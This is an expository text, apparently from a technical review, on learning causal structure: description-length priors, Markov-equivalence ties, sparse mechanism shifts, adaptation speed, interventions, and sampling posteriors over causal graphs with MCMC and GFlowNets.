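Using K means that a long match between two objects doesn't always point to a causal link. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. The match would normally suggest that they had been in contact. But if the digits are those of π, they could easily have chosen the string separately, because it has a short description.

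Janzing and Schölkopf then apply the idea to the mechanisms themselves. They accept a causal graph only if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of its mechanisms:

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = Σⱼ K(P(Xⱼ | parents of Xⱼ))

again up to a constant. They note that a Bayesian can treat each K on the right as the negative logarithm of a prior probability. This makes the formula a description-length prior on mechanisms.

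A counting argument explains why the causal split should usually be shorter. Suppose there are 1,000 possible distributions for a cause and 1,000 possible mechanisms. Picking the distribution takes about 10 bits, and so does picking the mechanism, so the causal split takes about 20. In the reversed split, the distribution of the effect and the probability of the cause given the effect each depend on both choices. Each can therefore take up to a million forms and need up to 20 bits, for a total of up to 40. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the reversed split is at most twice as long, apart from a constant.

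They illustrate the waste with a two-way switch that shifts the average of a noisy reading. In the causal direction, the description consists of a coin flip for the switch and a bell curve whose average depends on the switch's position. In the other direction, it consists of a two-humped distribution of readings and an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of each switch position for a given reading. The position and slope of the S-curve have to match the position and width of the humps, so the same numbers appear in both parts. If the S-curve changed alone, the readings for each switch position would no longer follow a bell curve.

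Kolmogorov complexity, K, can't be computed, so *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses the minimum description length principle instead. This principle measures description length within a chosen class of models rather than over all programs.

### When opposite arrows tie

Small mechanisms aren't necessarily causal ones. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independencies, but they can still imply different causal effects. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows this with three variables that have linear relationships and Gaussian noise. In the chain X → Y → W, raising X by one unit might raise Y by 2, and raising Y by one unit might raise W by 3, so X has a total effect of 6 on W. The reversed chain and the fork X ← Y → W fit the same data equally well, but both imply that changing X has no effect on W.

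Many Bayesian scores tie in such cases. *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks* (2026) gives a short proof of an older theorem about scores of the form

P(data | graph) = ∏ᵢ P(data on xᵢ and its parents) / P(data on the parents)

Any score of this form gives Markov equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood. With two variables, the marginal likelihoods of X → Y and Y → X both equal P(data on X and Y). Heckerman and Geiger assumed such ties in *Likelihoods and Parameter Priors for Bayesian Networks* (1995) and called this assumption likelihood equivalence. According to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), even infinite observational data can't single out one graph in an equivalence class unless the modeller restricts the form of the mechanisms. Ni explains that one restriction that works is assuming linear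 mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise.

Description length doesn't determine causal direction by itself. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out that the algorithmic Markov condition identifies only the Markov equivalence class. The direction comes from the further postulate that the mechanisms have separate descriptions.

But a tie isn't inevitable. Heckerman and colleagues argue that scores should tie if arrows stand only for independencies, but need not if arrows stand for causes. They also note that uniform priors, like those in the laptop example, break the tie. The lawn shows how. Take 1,000 mornings with rain on 200 and wet grass on 640, and ignore the sprinkler. Everything in the two scores cancels except the totals for each variable, and the odds for rain → grass over grass → rain are

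(641 × 361) / (201 × 801) ≈ 1.4

The answer is right, but for a bad reason, because the formula favours as the cause whichever variable is further from an even split. Suppose it rains every other morning in another county, and the rules for the sprinkler and the grass are unchanged. The grass is then wet on about 775 mornings in 1,000, and the odds become 1.4 to 1 in favour of wet grass causing rain. Collecting data on more mornings doesn't help, because the odds settle at a fixed value.

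Dhir and colleagues argue that this kind of asymmetry can be useful with better priors. The principle of independent causal mechanisms recommends independent priors on P(X) and P(Y | X). The same beliefs can also be expressed as priors on P(Y) and P(X | Y). If these are not independent, models of the two causal directions must assign different probabilities to some datasets, even if both can fit any distribution perfectly. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) restates this criterion and notes its similarity to the principle.

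A difference between the scores doesn't guarantee the right answer. Dhir and colleagues show that if the data really come from one of the two models, with equal prior odds, the probability of choosing the wrong direction is

P(error) = ½ · (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the datasets that the two models predict. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For two yes-or-no variables with uniform priors, the error is about 39% even with unlimited data, only somewhat better than the 50% from random guessing.

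Continuous variables can carry far more information about causal direction. Dhir and colleagues used a flexible model that passes random noise through unknown smooth functions. They estimated an error rate near zero on 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each. They then tested the model on five benchmark collections that it had not generated, and it had the highest score on four of them. On this scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model scored 78.3 on the Tübingen collection of real cause-effect pairs, compared with 76.6 for the best rival and 31.1 for a method that assumes linear mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise. So soft assumptions can work better than strict ones that are false. But 78.3 is well short of a perfect score, and the method assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

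Ties matter less for a world model because time order already determines the direction of arrows between steps. Ties can remain between variables within a step, such as the robot's location and its coffee, and interventions resolve these more reliably.

### Short theories with many arrows

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than the difference in complexity between two theories. Dhir and colleagues similarly point out that the results of minimum description length depend on the chosen encoding.

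The language also affects how much longer a mechanism's description gets with each added parent. Suppose a backup system runs only if all ten office computers are up. A full table for it has 1,024 rows, and with a short log the Occam effect would strongly favour fewer parents. A language that has a word for "all" needs only one short rule. The description therefore doubles in length with each parent when it is written as a full table, but not in every language.

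Gravity is an extreme example. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In a model of the Sun and the eight planets, every body attracts every other, so none of the arrows among the 36 pairs is missing. Even so, the theory consists of one mechanism, one constant and nine masses. A learner that fitted a separate strength for each pair would need 36 numbers. With 100 bodies it would need 4,950, while Newton's law needs 100 masses and G.

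A sparser theory would have only the Sun attract the planets. It keeps 8 of the 36 pairs and needs only the Sun's mass, but it adds an exception to the general law. It might well have the higher posterior when observations are rough, but it fails when they are precise. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it should be from its pull on Uranus, a pull that the sparser theory leaves out.

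A prior for short descriptions therefore favours reuse at least as much as it favours few arrows.

Reuse conflicts with a strict reading of independent mechanisms. If ten computers in an office follow the same table, one description covers them all, so the shortest description of the office is much shorter than ten separate descriptions. This violates Janzing and Schölkopf's condition for accepting a graph. They would look for a causal link behind the mechanisms. When two machines emit the same string, for example, they suggest that the same engineer may have designed both. In the office, the link could be a common manufacturer. Parameter independence also conflicts with reuse in practice, because a learner that had watched nine identical laptops would have to learn the tenth from scratch. A reasonable repair is to require independence between the mechanisms in a shared library, not between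 the copies in use.

### The evidence argument applied to robots

Most learned world models are neural networks, for which the marginal likelihood is hard to compute, as *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) notes. Ordinary training also searches for one good setting of the weights instead of averaging over all settings, so it doesn't apply the Occam penalty automatically. A designer can still use the Bayesian argument to choose a structure before training.

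Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026), in *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning*, do this for robot policies. They separate facts about the world, such as joint limits and sensor geometry, from facts about the task, such as which goal comes first. A robot arm's joint limits stay the same when its goal changes, so they argue that this split matches the independence in the data. Their argument approximates the marginal likelihood as

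P(data | model) ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior volume / prior volume)

where the volumes measure the range of parameter values that are plausible after and before the data. The ratio of volumes is the Occam factor. They compare a factored policy with a single end-to-end network:

log of the evidence ratio ≈ log[V_network / (V_world · V_task)] + difference in best-fit log-likelihood

Each V is a prior volume. Engineers write the world part by hand, so it has almost nothing to learn and V_world is about 1. The network has an enormous prior volume, which puts it at a disadvantage.

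The comparison leaves out the posterior volumes. A weight that the data don't constrain has a posterior as wide as its prior, so it adds no penalty, like the arrow from a server that never went down. The penalty on a network is therefore smaller than its size suggests.

For their experiments, Sebastián and colleagues combined a hand-built graph of physical relationships with a small learned policy, which decides how much weight to give the different directions of improvement that the graph suggests. They used three tasks:

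- In the search task, a quadrotor and a ground robot find and collect targets.
- In the handover task, two arms pass an object around an obstacle.
- In the pressure-plate task, some robots have to hold a door open by standing on a plate while others go through.

The end-to-end networks scored near zero on all three tasks. The factored policy did about as well as good hand-written heuristics on the search task and clearly beat every alternative on the other two. When trained with two to six search targets and tested with ten, it lost only 5% of its performance. On real robots, without retraining, it succeeded in all 16 search trials, 9 of 10 handovers and 7 of 8 pressure-plate trials.

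These results are strong evidence for the combined system but weaker evidence for factoring. The end-to-end networks had to learn the physics from data, while the factored policy started with a correct model of it. The advantage could come more from that knowledge than from the split. The experiments also separate the world from the task, but don't compare ways of dividing the world itself into mechanisms. Sebastián and colleagues describe their argument as a motivation, not a general proof, and acknowledge that the assumption that V_world is about 1 may fail when a robot has to learn part of its world model from data.

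## How changes in the world reveal the causal factorisation

Weather records from one county hardly settle whether rain wets grass or wet grass brings rain. Records from two counties with different weather say much more. Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings in one county and 50% in the other, and the rules for sprinklers and grass are the same in both. Leaving the sprinkler out as a variable, the factors are:

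| Factor | Drier county | Wetter county |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain → grass** | | |
| P(rain) | 20% | 50% |
| P(wet, if rain) | 100% | 100% |
| P(wet, if no rain) | 55% | 55% |
| **Grass → rain** | | |
| P(wet) | 64% | 77.5% |
| P(rain, if wet) | 31% | 65% |
| P(rain, if dry) | 0% | 0% |

Only one mechanism changes in the causal factorisation, whereas both change in the reversed one. A learner with a prior that changes are local can use this difference to infer the causal direction.

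That expectation is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which Schölkopf and colleagues state for small changes in a distribution. They present it as a consequence of independent causal mechanisms, but it also requires an assumption about how often mechanisms change. If each of ten mechanisms changed independently with probability 90%, nine would change on average.

### Counting the mechanisms that change

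*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that the lawn example is typical. When X causes Y, a change in either P(X) or P(Y | X) changes both P(Y) and P(X | Y). So if exactly one causal mechanism changes, the correct arrow is the one whose split has only one change. If both mechanisms change, both splits have two changes, and comparing them doesn't identify the correct arrow.

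The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out coincidental cancellations. Suppose that in the drier county the chance of wet grass falls from 100% to 60% on rainy mornings and rises from 55% to 65% on the others. The two changes cancel, so the grass is still wet on 64% of mornings overall. Only P(rain | wet) changes in the reversed split, so the two splits tie at one change each.

For more variables, Perry and colleagues compare every pair of environments and count the factors that differ:

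score(graph) = Σ over pairs of environments (number of factors P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ) that differ)

The true graph always has the lowest score, though other graphs may tie with it. How many environments does it take to break the ties? Suppose every mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two environments. With n environments and M graphs that imply the same independencies, the probability that a tie remains is at most

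M · (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

Three variables that are all connected have six such graphs. With ρ at 50%, 34 environments bring the bound below 5%. With ρ at 10% or 90%, it takes 102. So rare changes are nearly as unhelpful as constant change, because a mechanism that never changes can't reveal anything.

Comparing environments in pairs also matters. Given enough time, every mechanism changes at least once, so a learner that pools all the records will find that every mechanism has changed. Perry and colleagues saw this in simulations with six variables and error-free tests. As they added environments, the pairwise method recovered the whole graph, while a pooled method recovered no arrow directions beyond those a single environment would have given.

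They also tested the score on measurements of 11 proteins in cells under 9 experimental conditions. Most of the resulting arrows matched the network biologists accept. The rest have a disputed direction or may belong to feedback loops. This is encouraging, but one network with some uncertain arrows can't show how often the method would be right elsewhere.

### Speed of adaptation as a signal

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, look for the causal arrow between two variables, A and B, without testing which mechanisms changed. They train two models, A → B and B → A, on plenty of data from one distribution, then adapt both to a few examples from a changed distribution. They expect the model with the correct arrow to adapt faster.

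Their argument starts by counting parameters. If A causes B and each has ten possible values, the causal model needs 9 free parameters for P(A) and 90 for P(B | A), or 99 in total. The reversed model, P(B)P(A | B), also has 99. If P(A) then changes while P(B | A) stays the same, the causal model has to relearn only 9 parameters, while the reversed model may have to relearn all 99. If the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters to relearn, the causal model should need far fewer examples.

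But nobody tells the causal model which 90 numbers to leave alone. It updates all of its parameters by gradient descent, nudging each in the direction that makes the latest example more probable. The unchanged mechanism stays put because the nudges cancel on average. Since log P(a, b) = log P(a) + log P(b | a), the parameters θ of P(B | A) get their gradient only from the second term. Averaged over the new distribution P*, it is

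Σₐ P*(a) · Σ_b P(b | a) · ∇ log P_θ(b | a)

If the model learned the mechanism correctly, P(b | a) equals P_θ(b | a), and the inner sum becomes Σ_b ∇P_θ(b | a). This is the gradient of Σ_b P_θ(b | a), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

In the lawn example, the model gives a 55% chance of wet grass on rainless mornings. Training on a wet one pushes this number up with strength 1/0.55, and training on a dry one pushes it down with strength 1/0.45. The grass is wet on 55% of rainless mornings, so the average push is 0.55/0.55 − 0.45/0.45 = 0, however often it rains. The average is no longer zero if the mechanism has changed, if the model learned it badly, or if the model has the wrong parents. Single examples still move the parameters a little, because the pushes cancel only on average.

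To turn speed into a signal, Bengio and colleagues score each model by how well it predicts during adaptation. The model gives a probability to the next example, then updates on it, and so on. The product of these probabilities is its score L. The learner's belief in A → B is σ(γ), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number γ into a probability. It tries to reduce

R = −log[ σ(γ) · L(A → B) + (1 − σ(γ)) · L(B → A) ]

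The gradient of R with respect to γ is the current belief minus the posterior belief after the new examples. For example, if the learner starts at 50% and A → B assigns the examples three times as much probability as the alternative does, the posterior is 75%. The gradient is then −0.25, so a step of gradient descent raises γ. This closely resembles comparing marginal likelihoods, which can also be computed by predicting each observation from the ones before it and multiplying the probabilities. Here, though, gradient descent does the updating instead of Bayes' rule.

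In the main experiment, Bengio and colleagues drew 100 training distributions over two ten-valued variables and changed P(A) in 100 ways for each. The causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest gap during the first 10 to 20 examples. The gap then closed, since both models can represent any distribution once they have enough data. Many short episodes are therefore more useful than one long one. In a further experiment, the belief in the correct arrow rose from 50% to nearly 100% within 500 episodes, both for variables with 10 values and for those with 100.

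These results all come from simple synthetic data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage would have been smaller if P(B | A) had changed instead of P(A).

### When the reversed model adapts faster

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the advantage can also reverse. They begin with a gap in the counting argument. The usual guarantees for gradient descent don't depend on how many parameters have to change. After T steps, the expected error is at most

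(δ / c + c · B²) / (2√T)

where c sets the step size, B limits the size of the gradients, and δ is the squared distance between the parameters before the change and the best parameters after it. B is the same for both models, so what separates them is δ. Simulations supported this, as models that started closer to their new optimum generally adapted faster.

When the cause changes, the distances agree with the parameter count. The models store each distribution as a list of scores, which are log probabilities up to a constant. By Bayes' rule, the score of x given y is the score of x plus terms that depend only on the unchanged mechanism. When the scores for X shift, each row of P(X | Y) therefore shifts by the same amount. There are K rows, one for each value of Y, so the squared distance the parameters must move is at least K times as large in the reversed model as in the causal one. For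 ten values that is a factor of at least 10, close to the parameter-count ratio of 99/9 = 11.

A change in the effect is different. Suppose an outside influence gives Y a new distribution that ignores X. The causal model has to rewrite every row of P(Y | X) to match it. The reversed model has to rewrite P(Y) once and turn each row of P(X | Y) into P(X). If the new distribution of Y is far from the old one, the causal model pays for that distance K times and the reversed model pays once. Le Priol and colleagues make this exact:

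δ(causal) − δ(reversed) = (K − 1) · (‖s*_Y − c‖² − R²)

Here s*_Y is the list of scores for the new distribution of Y, while the point c (not the step size above) and the radius R depend only on the distribution before the change. The causal model is closer to its optimum only if the new scores fall within R of c. In the extreme case, the cause has almost no influence on its effect, so when a ten-valued effect changes, the reversed model must relearn about 9 numbers and the causal model about 90.

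Even a very sparse change in the right mechanism may not help. If only one row of P(Y | X) changes and both variables have 20 values, 19 parameters change in the causal model and up to 399 in the reversed one, but the two distances are on a similar scale. In simulations with uniformly drawn distributions, the causal model had no significant advantage.

The way of drawing the distributions also affects the results. Le Priol and colleagues used 20-valued variables and two priors, a uniform one and a sparse one that puts most of the probability on a few values:

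| What changed | Uniform prior | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Causal model clearly faster | Causal model slightly faster |
| The effect | Reversed model faster | No consistent winner |
| Equal mix of both | Causal model faster | No signal |

Bengio and colleagues used the uniform prior, which gives evidence of the arrow's direction even without a change, as it did with rain and grass. This evidence is weak for two-valued variables, but for ten-valued ones it identifies the direction with an error rate of only about 0.1%. A learner that knew the prior could therefore have found the direction in the original experiment from the training data alone. The sparse prior removes this evidence and most of the causal model's advantage.

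Later comparisons mildly favour causal models. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models and overfit less, with updates concentrated in the modules that had changed. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) applies the same distance measure to models that include a sensitive attribute, and finds that the causal model starts closer in some cases and ties with the other model in one.

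So the causal model does not always adapt fastest. The zero average gradient still holds, as does the large advantage when the cause changes, but having fewer mechanisms to change does not guarantee faster adaptation. When an intervention on the effect makes the reversed model faster, the causal factorisation usually still has one changed mechanism and the reversed factorisation has two. Counting changed mechanisms would then find the right causal direction, even though comparing adaptation speeds would find the wrong one. For learning the graph, it seems better to identify which mechanisms changed than to compare how fast the models adapt.

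### What interventions can identify

The causal factorisation is easier to find when the experimenter knows which variable she changed. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) gives the basic rule that adding data from an intervention on one variable to ordinary observations determines the direction of every arrow touching that variable.

Observations alone can't distinguish the chain X → Y → W from its reversal or from the fork X ← Y → W. If the chain is the true structure, intervening on Y settles both arrows, because W responds and X doesn't. Intervening on W changes neither X nor Y, which rules out the reversed chain but not the fork. Intervening on X changes Y, which leaves only the original chain. A well-chosen intervention can therefore settle an arrow between two other variables, as intervening on X does for the arrow from Y to W.

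These examples use interventions that fix a variable from outside. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) extends the theory to soft interventions.

Often nobody recorded what changed. Suppose someone in the office adjusts the settings of one or more of the ten computers overnight without telling anyone. There are 1,023 possible sets of affected machines, so the learner has to find the targets as well as the graph. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) shows that the learner can in the end determine as much of the graph as if it knew the targets, provided it also has data from before any intervention. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) reports the same for interventions that may also change a variable's parents, assuming a form of faithfulness.

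One way to do it is to score a graph and a list of targets together:

score = best log-likelihood − λ₁ · (number of arrows) − λ₂ · (number of targets)

The second penalty encodes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, since an extra changed mechanism raises the score only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) proves that, under its assumptions and with small enough penalties, maximising the score recovers the true targets and narrows the graph down as far as those interventions allow. These theorems assume unlimited data, however, and with a short log, having to infer the targets adds another source of error.

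### Whether causal inference needs its own tools

In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner argue that the language of graphs and interventions used so far is not strictly necessary. They propose writing down one joint distribution over every setting of interest, including hypothetical ones, and then applying ordinary probability theory.

They use aspirin as an example. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, so larger doses go with longer headaches, even in a model where aspirin does nothing. A regression of headache length on dose would therefore mislead. To find the effect of assigning a dose, they describe two worlds. In the observed world, severity z influences the dose t, and both influence the duration y. In the other world, marked with stars, an experimenter sets the dose. The joint distribution is

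P(θ) · [ ∏ᵢ P(zᵢ | θ) P(tᵢ | zᵢ, θ) P(yᵢ | zᵢ, tᵢ, θ) ] · P(z* | θ) Q(t*) P(y* | z*, t*, θ)

Both worlds share the parameters θ, so data from the first inform predictions about the second. Q puts all its probability on the assigned dose, t*. In their model, the expected headache duration for fixed parameters is proportional to (t*)⁻ᶜ, where c measures how well aspirin works. If c is 1, doubling the dose halves the expected duration, and if c is 0, the dose makes no difference. The calculation doesn't use Pearl's do-notation, which they regard as convenient shorthand for such joint distributions.

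Counterfactuals work similarly, except that the two worlds also share facts about one individual. For example, if a friend took one tablet, we might ask whether two would have cured her headache before the exam. Both worlds should share the severity of her headache. Whether they should share the remaining noise depends on what it represents. Her body weight would be the same in both, but a manufacturing error in a particular tablet might not be. A structural causal model requires the two worlds to share all the noise, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider too rigid for some questions.

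Pearl has long held that statistics needs an extra operator to express causal questions, while the statistician Andrew Gelman finds the causal machinery an unnecessary complication. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the dispute is mostly about words. Pearl is right if "statistical" covers only associations among observed variables, but not if it covers any probability model. They don't want to abolish causal notation, and they call its insights useful.

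In the lawn example, suppose we have 1,000 mornings from each county, with counts in exact proportion to the table above, and uniform priors on every number. Each model uses the same mechanism in both counties wherever that fits. The rain → grass model needs four numbers because the counties share one rule for grass, while the grass → rain model needs six because both of its mechanisms differ between counties. Ordinary probability then favours rain → grass by about 2,000 to 1, through the familiar Occam effect applied to both counties at once, and the odds grow with more data.

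But the modeller still needs a causal assumption, which is now that settings can share mechanisms. With two counties, the modeller can learn from the data which mechanisms stay the same. In the aspirin example, there are no data from the world with assigned doses, so the modeller has to assume that aspirin works there as it does in the observed world. The choice between Markov equivalent graphs matters for the same reason.

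A world model therefore doesn't logically need an explicit causal graph. A monolithic model that takes actions as inputs can learn the effects of interventions that occur often enough in its training data, as ordinary conditional predictions. For interventions it has never seen, something has to determine what stays the same. A designer can build that in as a graph, or hope that a large network learns it from varied data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that probabilistic programs are another option, and can express models that a fixed graph can't.

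### Whether real changes are sparse

There is little direct evidence on whether changes usually affect only a few mechanisms, because recent methods mostly assume this sparsity instead of measuring it. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) assumes that each intervention on a cell affects only a few hidden components. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) requires each mechanism to have a less than 50% chance of differing between two contexts, and says this commonly holds when interventions cause the shifts.

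*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which covers applications to social surveys, uses a softer assumption. It places a Beta(1,9) prior, with a mean of 10%, on the probability that a mechanism changes in a new domain. If a mechanism clearly changed in 8 of 10 new domains, the posterior mean would rise to 45%. The model could therefore in principle infer that changes are dense, but it would need data from many domains to overcome a prior this strong.

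The best argument for sparsity comes from actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent can rarely influence many variables at once. For example, a robot that moves a cup doesn't affect the weather or the furniture. The argument is weaker for changes that nobody designed. Moving the lawn to another continent would change the rain, the dew, the soil and the gardener's habits all at once.

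Testing the hypothesis is hard because the number of mechanisms that change depends on which variables the model includes. The arrival of autumn changes the mechanisms for both rain and dew if a model of the lawn leaves out the season, but changes no mechanism if the season is a variable. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* similarly distinguishes shifts in the true mechanisms from the shifts that an observer sees, which can differ when there are hidden common causes or when the data come from a selected group.

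Testing whether changes are sparse also risks circularity, because a method that picks the graph with the fewest changes will tend to report few changes whether or not the world works that way. A fair test would need a graph established by other means and a large collection of natural changes to count. Perry and colleagues admit that sparsity is "not easily verifiable" and call it a hypothesis. They also suggest a weaker version that may be enough in practice, in which many mechanisms change a little but only a few change enough to detect.

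## Learning a distribution over causal graphs

When there is little data, several causal graphs may fit it equally well but predict different effects for the same action. For example, in a new 20-step log of the office, the file server and the print server were both up for 10 steps and both down for the other 10. The laptop was working after 8 of the steps with the servers up and after 2 with them down. The laptop probably depends on one of the servers, but nobody can tell which from this log because the servers were always up or down together.

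If the laptop has at most one parent and we use the same uniform priors as before, the two graphs with an arrow have the same marginal likelihood, which is 16 times that of the graph without an arrow. If all three graphs start out equally likely, the posterior probability of being the laptop's parent is about 48.5% for each server, and the probability that neither is the parent is about 3%.

Both servers are now down, and there is time to reboot only one. If the laptop depends on the file server, rebooting that server gives the laptop a 75% chance of working at the next step (the uniform prior lowers the estimate from 80%). If the laptop depends on the print server, the chance stays at 25%. A planner that kept only the file-server graph would predict 75%. Averaging over the posterior gives 50%, which better reflects the evidence in the log.

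Bengio and Hu warn in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that relying on a single model when many fit the data can produce confidently wrong answers. More data of the same kind may not help. If the servers went up and down together for another year, the competing graphs would still fit the data equally well, as Markov equivalent graphs often do.

### How many graphs there are

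The hypotheses are directed acyclic graphs, meaning sets of arrows that contain no loops. Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. That makes 27 combinations. Two of them are loops, which leaves 25. The number then grows very fast. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) gives the counts for 10 and 15 variables:

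| Variables | Directed acyclic graphs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 15 | about 2.4 × 10³⁵ |

At a million graphs a second, scoring every graph on ten variables would take about 130,000 years. Exact methods avoid scoring each graph separately by using local scores to sum over many graphs at once. But their running time still roughly triples with each extra variable, and *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about twenty variables.

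A world model can sometimes avoid the problem. If arrows run only from present values to next values, as in the office model, a learner can score each variable's parents separately. If each variable also has few parents and the prior factors by variable, the posterior over graphs is a product of small posteriors that are easy to compute exactly. The search becomes hard when variables influence each other within a time step, or when the data have no time order, as with measurements of genes or proteins in cells.

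### Random walks over graphs

The traditional way to sample from a posterior that's too large to list is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. For graphs, the simplest version is a random walk:

1. Start from any graph without loops.
2. Propose adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at random.
3. Reject the proposal if it creates a loop. Otherwise, accept it with probability min(1, new posterior / old posterior).
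4. Record the current graph and repeat.

The acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of two posteriors, so the sum over all graphs cancels. In the office example, the walk always accepts a proposal to add the file-server arrow to the empty graph, and accepts a proposal to delete it one time in 16. It therefore spends 16 times as long at the graph with the arrow as at the empty graph. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each graph equals that graph's posterior probability.

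The walk can take a very long time to converge. Most single-arrow changes to a good graph make it much worse, so the walk rarely moves. Nikzad and colleagues measured how often it accepted a proposed change on benchmark networks with 1,000 records each. It accepted 0.5% of proposals with 37 variables and 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, with 441 variables.

A bigger problem arises when two probable graphs differ by several arrows and every route between them passes through improbable graphs. If the graphs in between are a million times less probable, the walk may need millions of proposals to cross. Two runs can then settle near different graphs, and each run's samples will appear to show near certainty about a different answer.

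### Building a graph one arrow at a time

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the walk with a neural network that learns to build each graph from scratch. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in small steps and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. Researchers first used GFlowNets to propose varied molecules. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find the single object with the highest reward, whereas a GFlowNet should produce all the good ones.

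In DAG-GFlowNet, the reward of a graph G is the numerator of Bayes' rule, R(G) = P(G) · P(data | G). If the network samples graphs in proportion to this reward, it samples from the posterior.

The network starts with a graph that has no arrows, and at each step it either adds one arrow or stops. A mask rules out arrows that are already there and arrows that would close a loop. For example, once the graph has rain → sprinkler and sprinkler → grass, the mask leaves only rain → grass to add. To keep the mask current, the program stores which variables are upstream of which and updates that record after each addition, so it never has to search the whole graph for loops.

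Training has to set the probabilities of these choices. Let G′ be G with one more arrow. Deleu and colleagues train the network towards the condition

R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′)

Here P(G′ | G) is the probability of adding that arrow. P_B is a fixed backward rule that removes one of the arrows in G′ at random. A graph with k arrows can be built in k! different orders, and without P_B to correct for this, the network could give that graph too much probability.

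The condition describes a conserved flow. Let F(G) = R(G) / P(stop | G). Dividing both sides of the condition by the two stop probabilities gives F(G) · P(G′ | G) = F(G′) · P_B(G | G′). Summing over every G that leads to G′ shows that the flow into G′ equals F(G′). A fraction P(stop | G′) of that flow ends at G′, and the amount that ends there is R(G′).

With two variables there are three graphs. Suppose the empty graph has reward 1, and X → Y and Y → X each have reward 2. Markov equivalent graphs often tie like this. The network should stop at once 20% of the time and add each arrow 40% of the time. After adding an arrow it must stop, because no legal move is left. For X → Y, the condition is 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.4 × 1, which holds. The flow through the empty graph is 1 / 0.2 = 5, which gives the sum of all the rewards without adding them up.

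For larger graphs, the network starts with poor probabilities and improves them by gradient descent. Its loss is the square of the logarithm of the left side over the right side, which is zero when the condition holds. The rewards enter the loss only through R(G′) / R(G). Since one variable has gained one parent, the logarithm of this ratio is the change in that variable's local score. The program builds graphs with the current network, makes some random moves to explore, stores all the steps, and trains on batches from the store.

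After training, every sample is independent of the last, so the sampler can't get stuck on one good graph and miss another, as a walk can. The difficulty is in training, where the network encounters only a tiny fraction of the possible steps and has to generalise to the rest. If the loss isn't zero everywhere, the sampler draws graphs in only approximately the right proportions.

### Tests of DAG-GFlowNet

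With five variables, there are only 29,281 possible graphs, so Deleu and colleagues could check DAG-GFlowNet against the exact posterior. They generated 20 datasets of 100 records from random linear networks, scored every graph on each dataset, and compared the true posterior probability of each arrow with its frequency in DAG-GFlowNet's samples. The two agreed closely. On simulated networks with 20 variables and about 40 arrows, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with MCMC and other methods. With 50 variables it remained competitive, but its results varied more, partly because its neural network underfitted.

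DAG-GFlowNet did less well on real data. The test used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, with a published graph of 17 arrows as the reference. Deleu and colleagues counted how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the reference. DAG-GFlowNet needed 22.9 changes on average and the basic MCMC walk 22.7. The best method needed 18.1, mainly because it proposed few arrows. An empty graph would need only 17. They also measured how well each method ranks true arrows above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.54, and all seven methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Deleu and colleagues caution that the reference graph may be incomplete, so we can't tell from these results whether the sampling or the reference is at fault.

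Adding experiments helped more than changing the sampler. With 5,400 measurements from nine conditions, six of them interventions, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.70 on the ranking measure and MCMC scored 0.67. An earlier exact calculation of the arrow probabilities reached 0.82, so approximation error probably explains much of the remaining gap.

The variety of the samples matters as well as their accuracy. On the 853 measurements, DAG-GFlowNet covered many equivalence classes and often several graphs within one class, as samples from the posterior should. Another method, BCD Nets, produced only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples.

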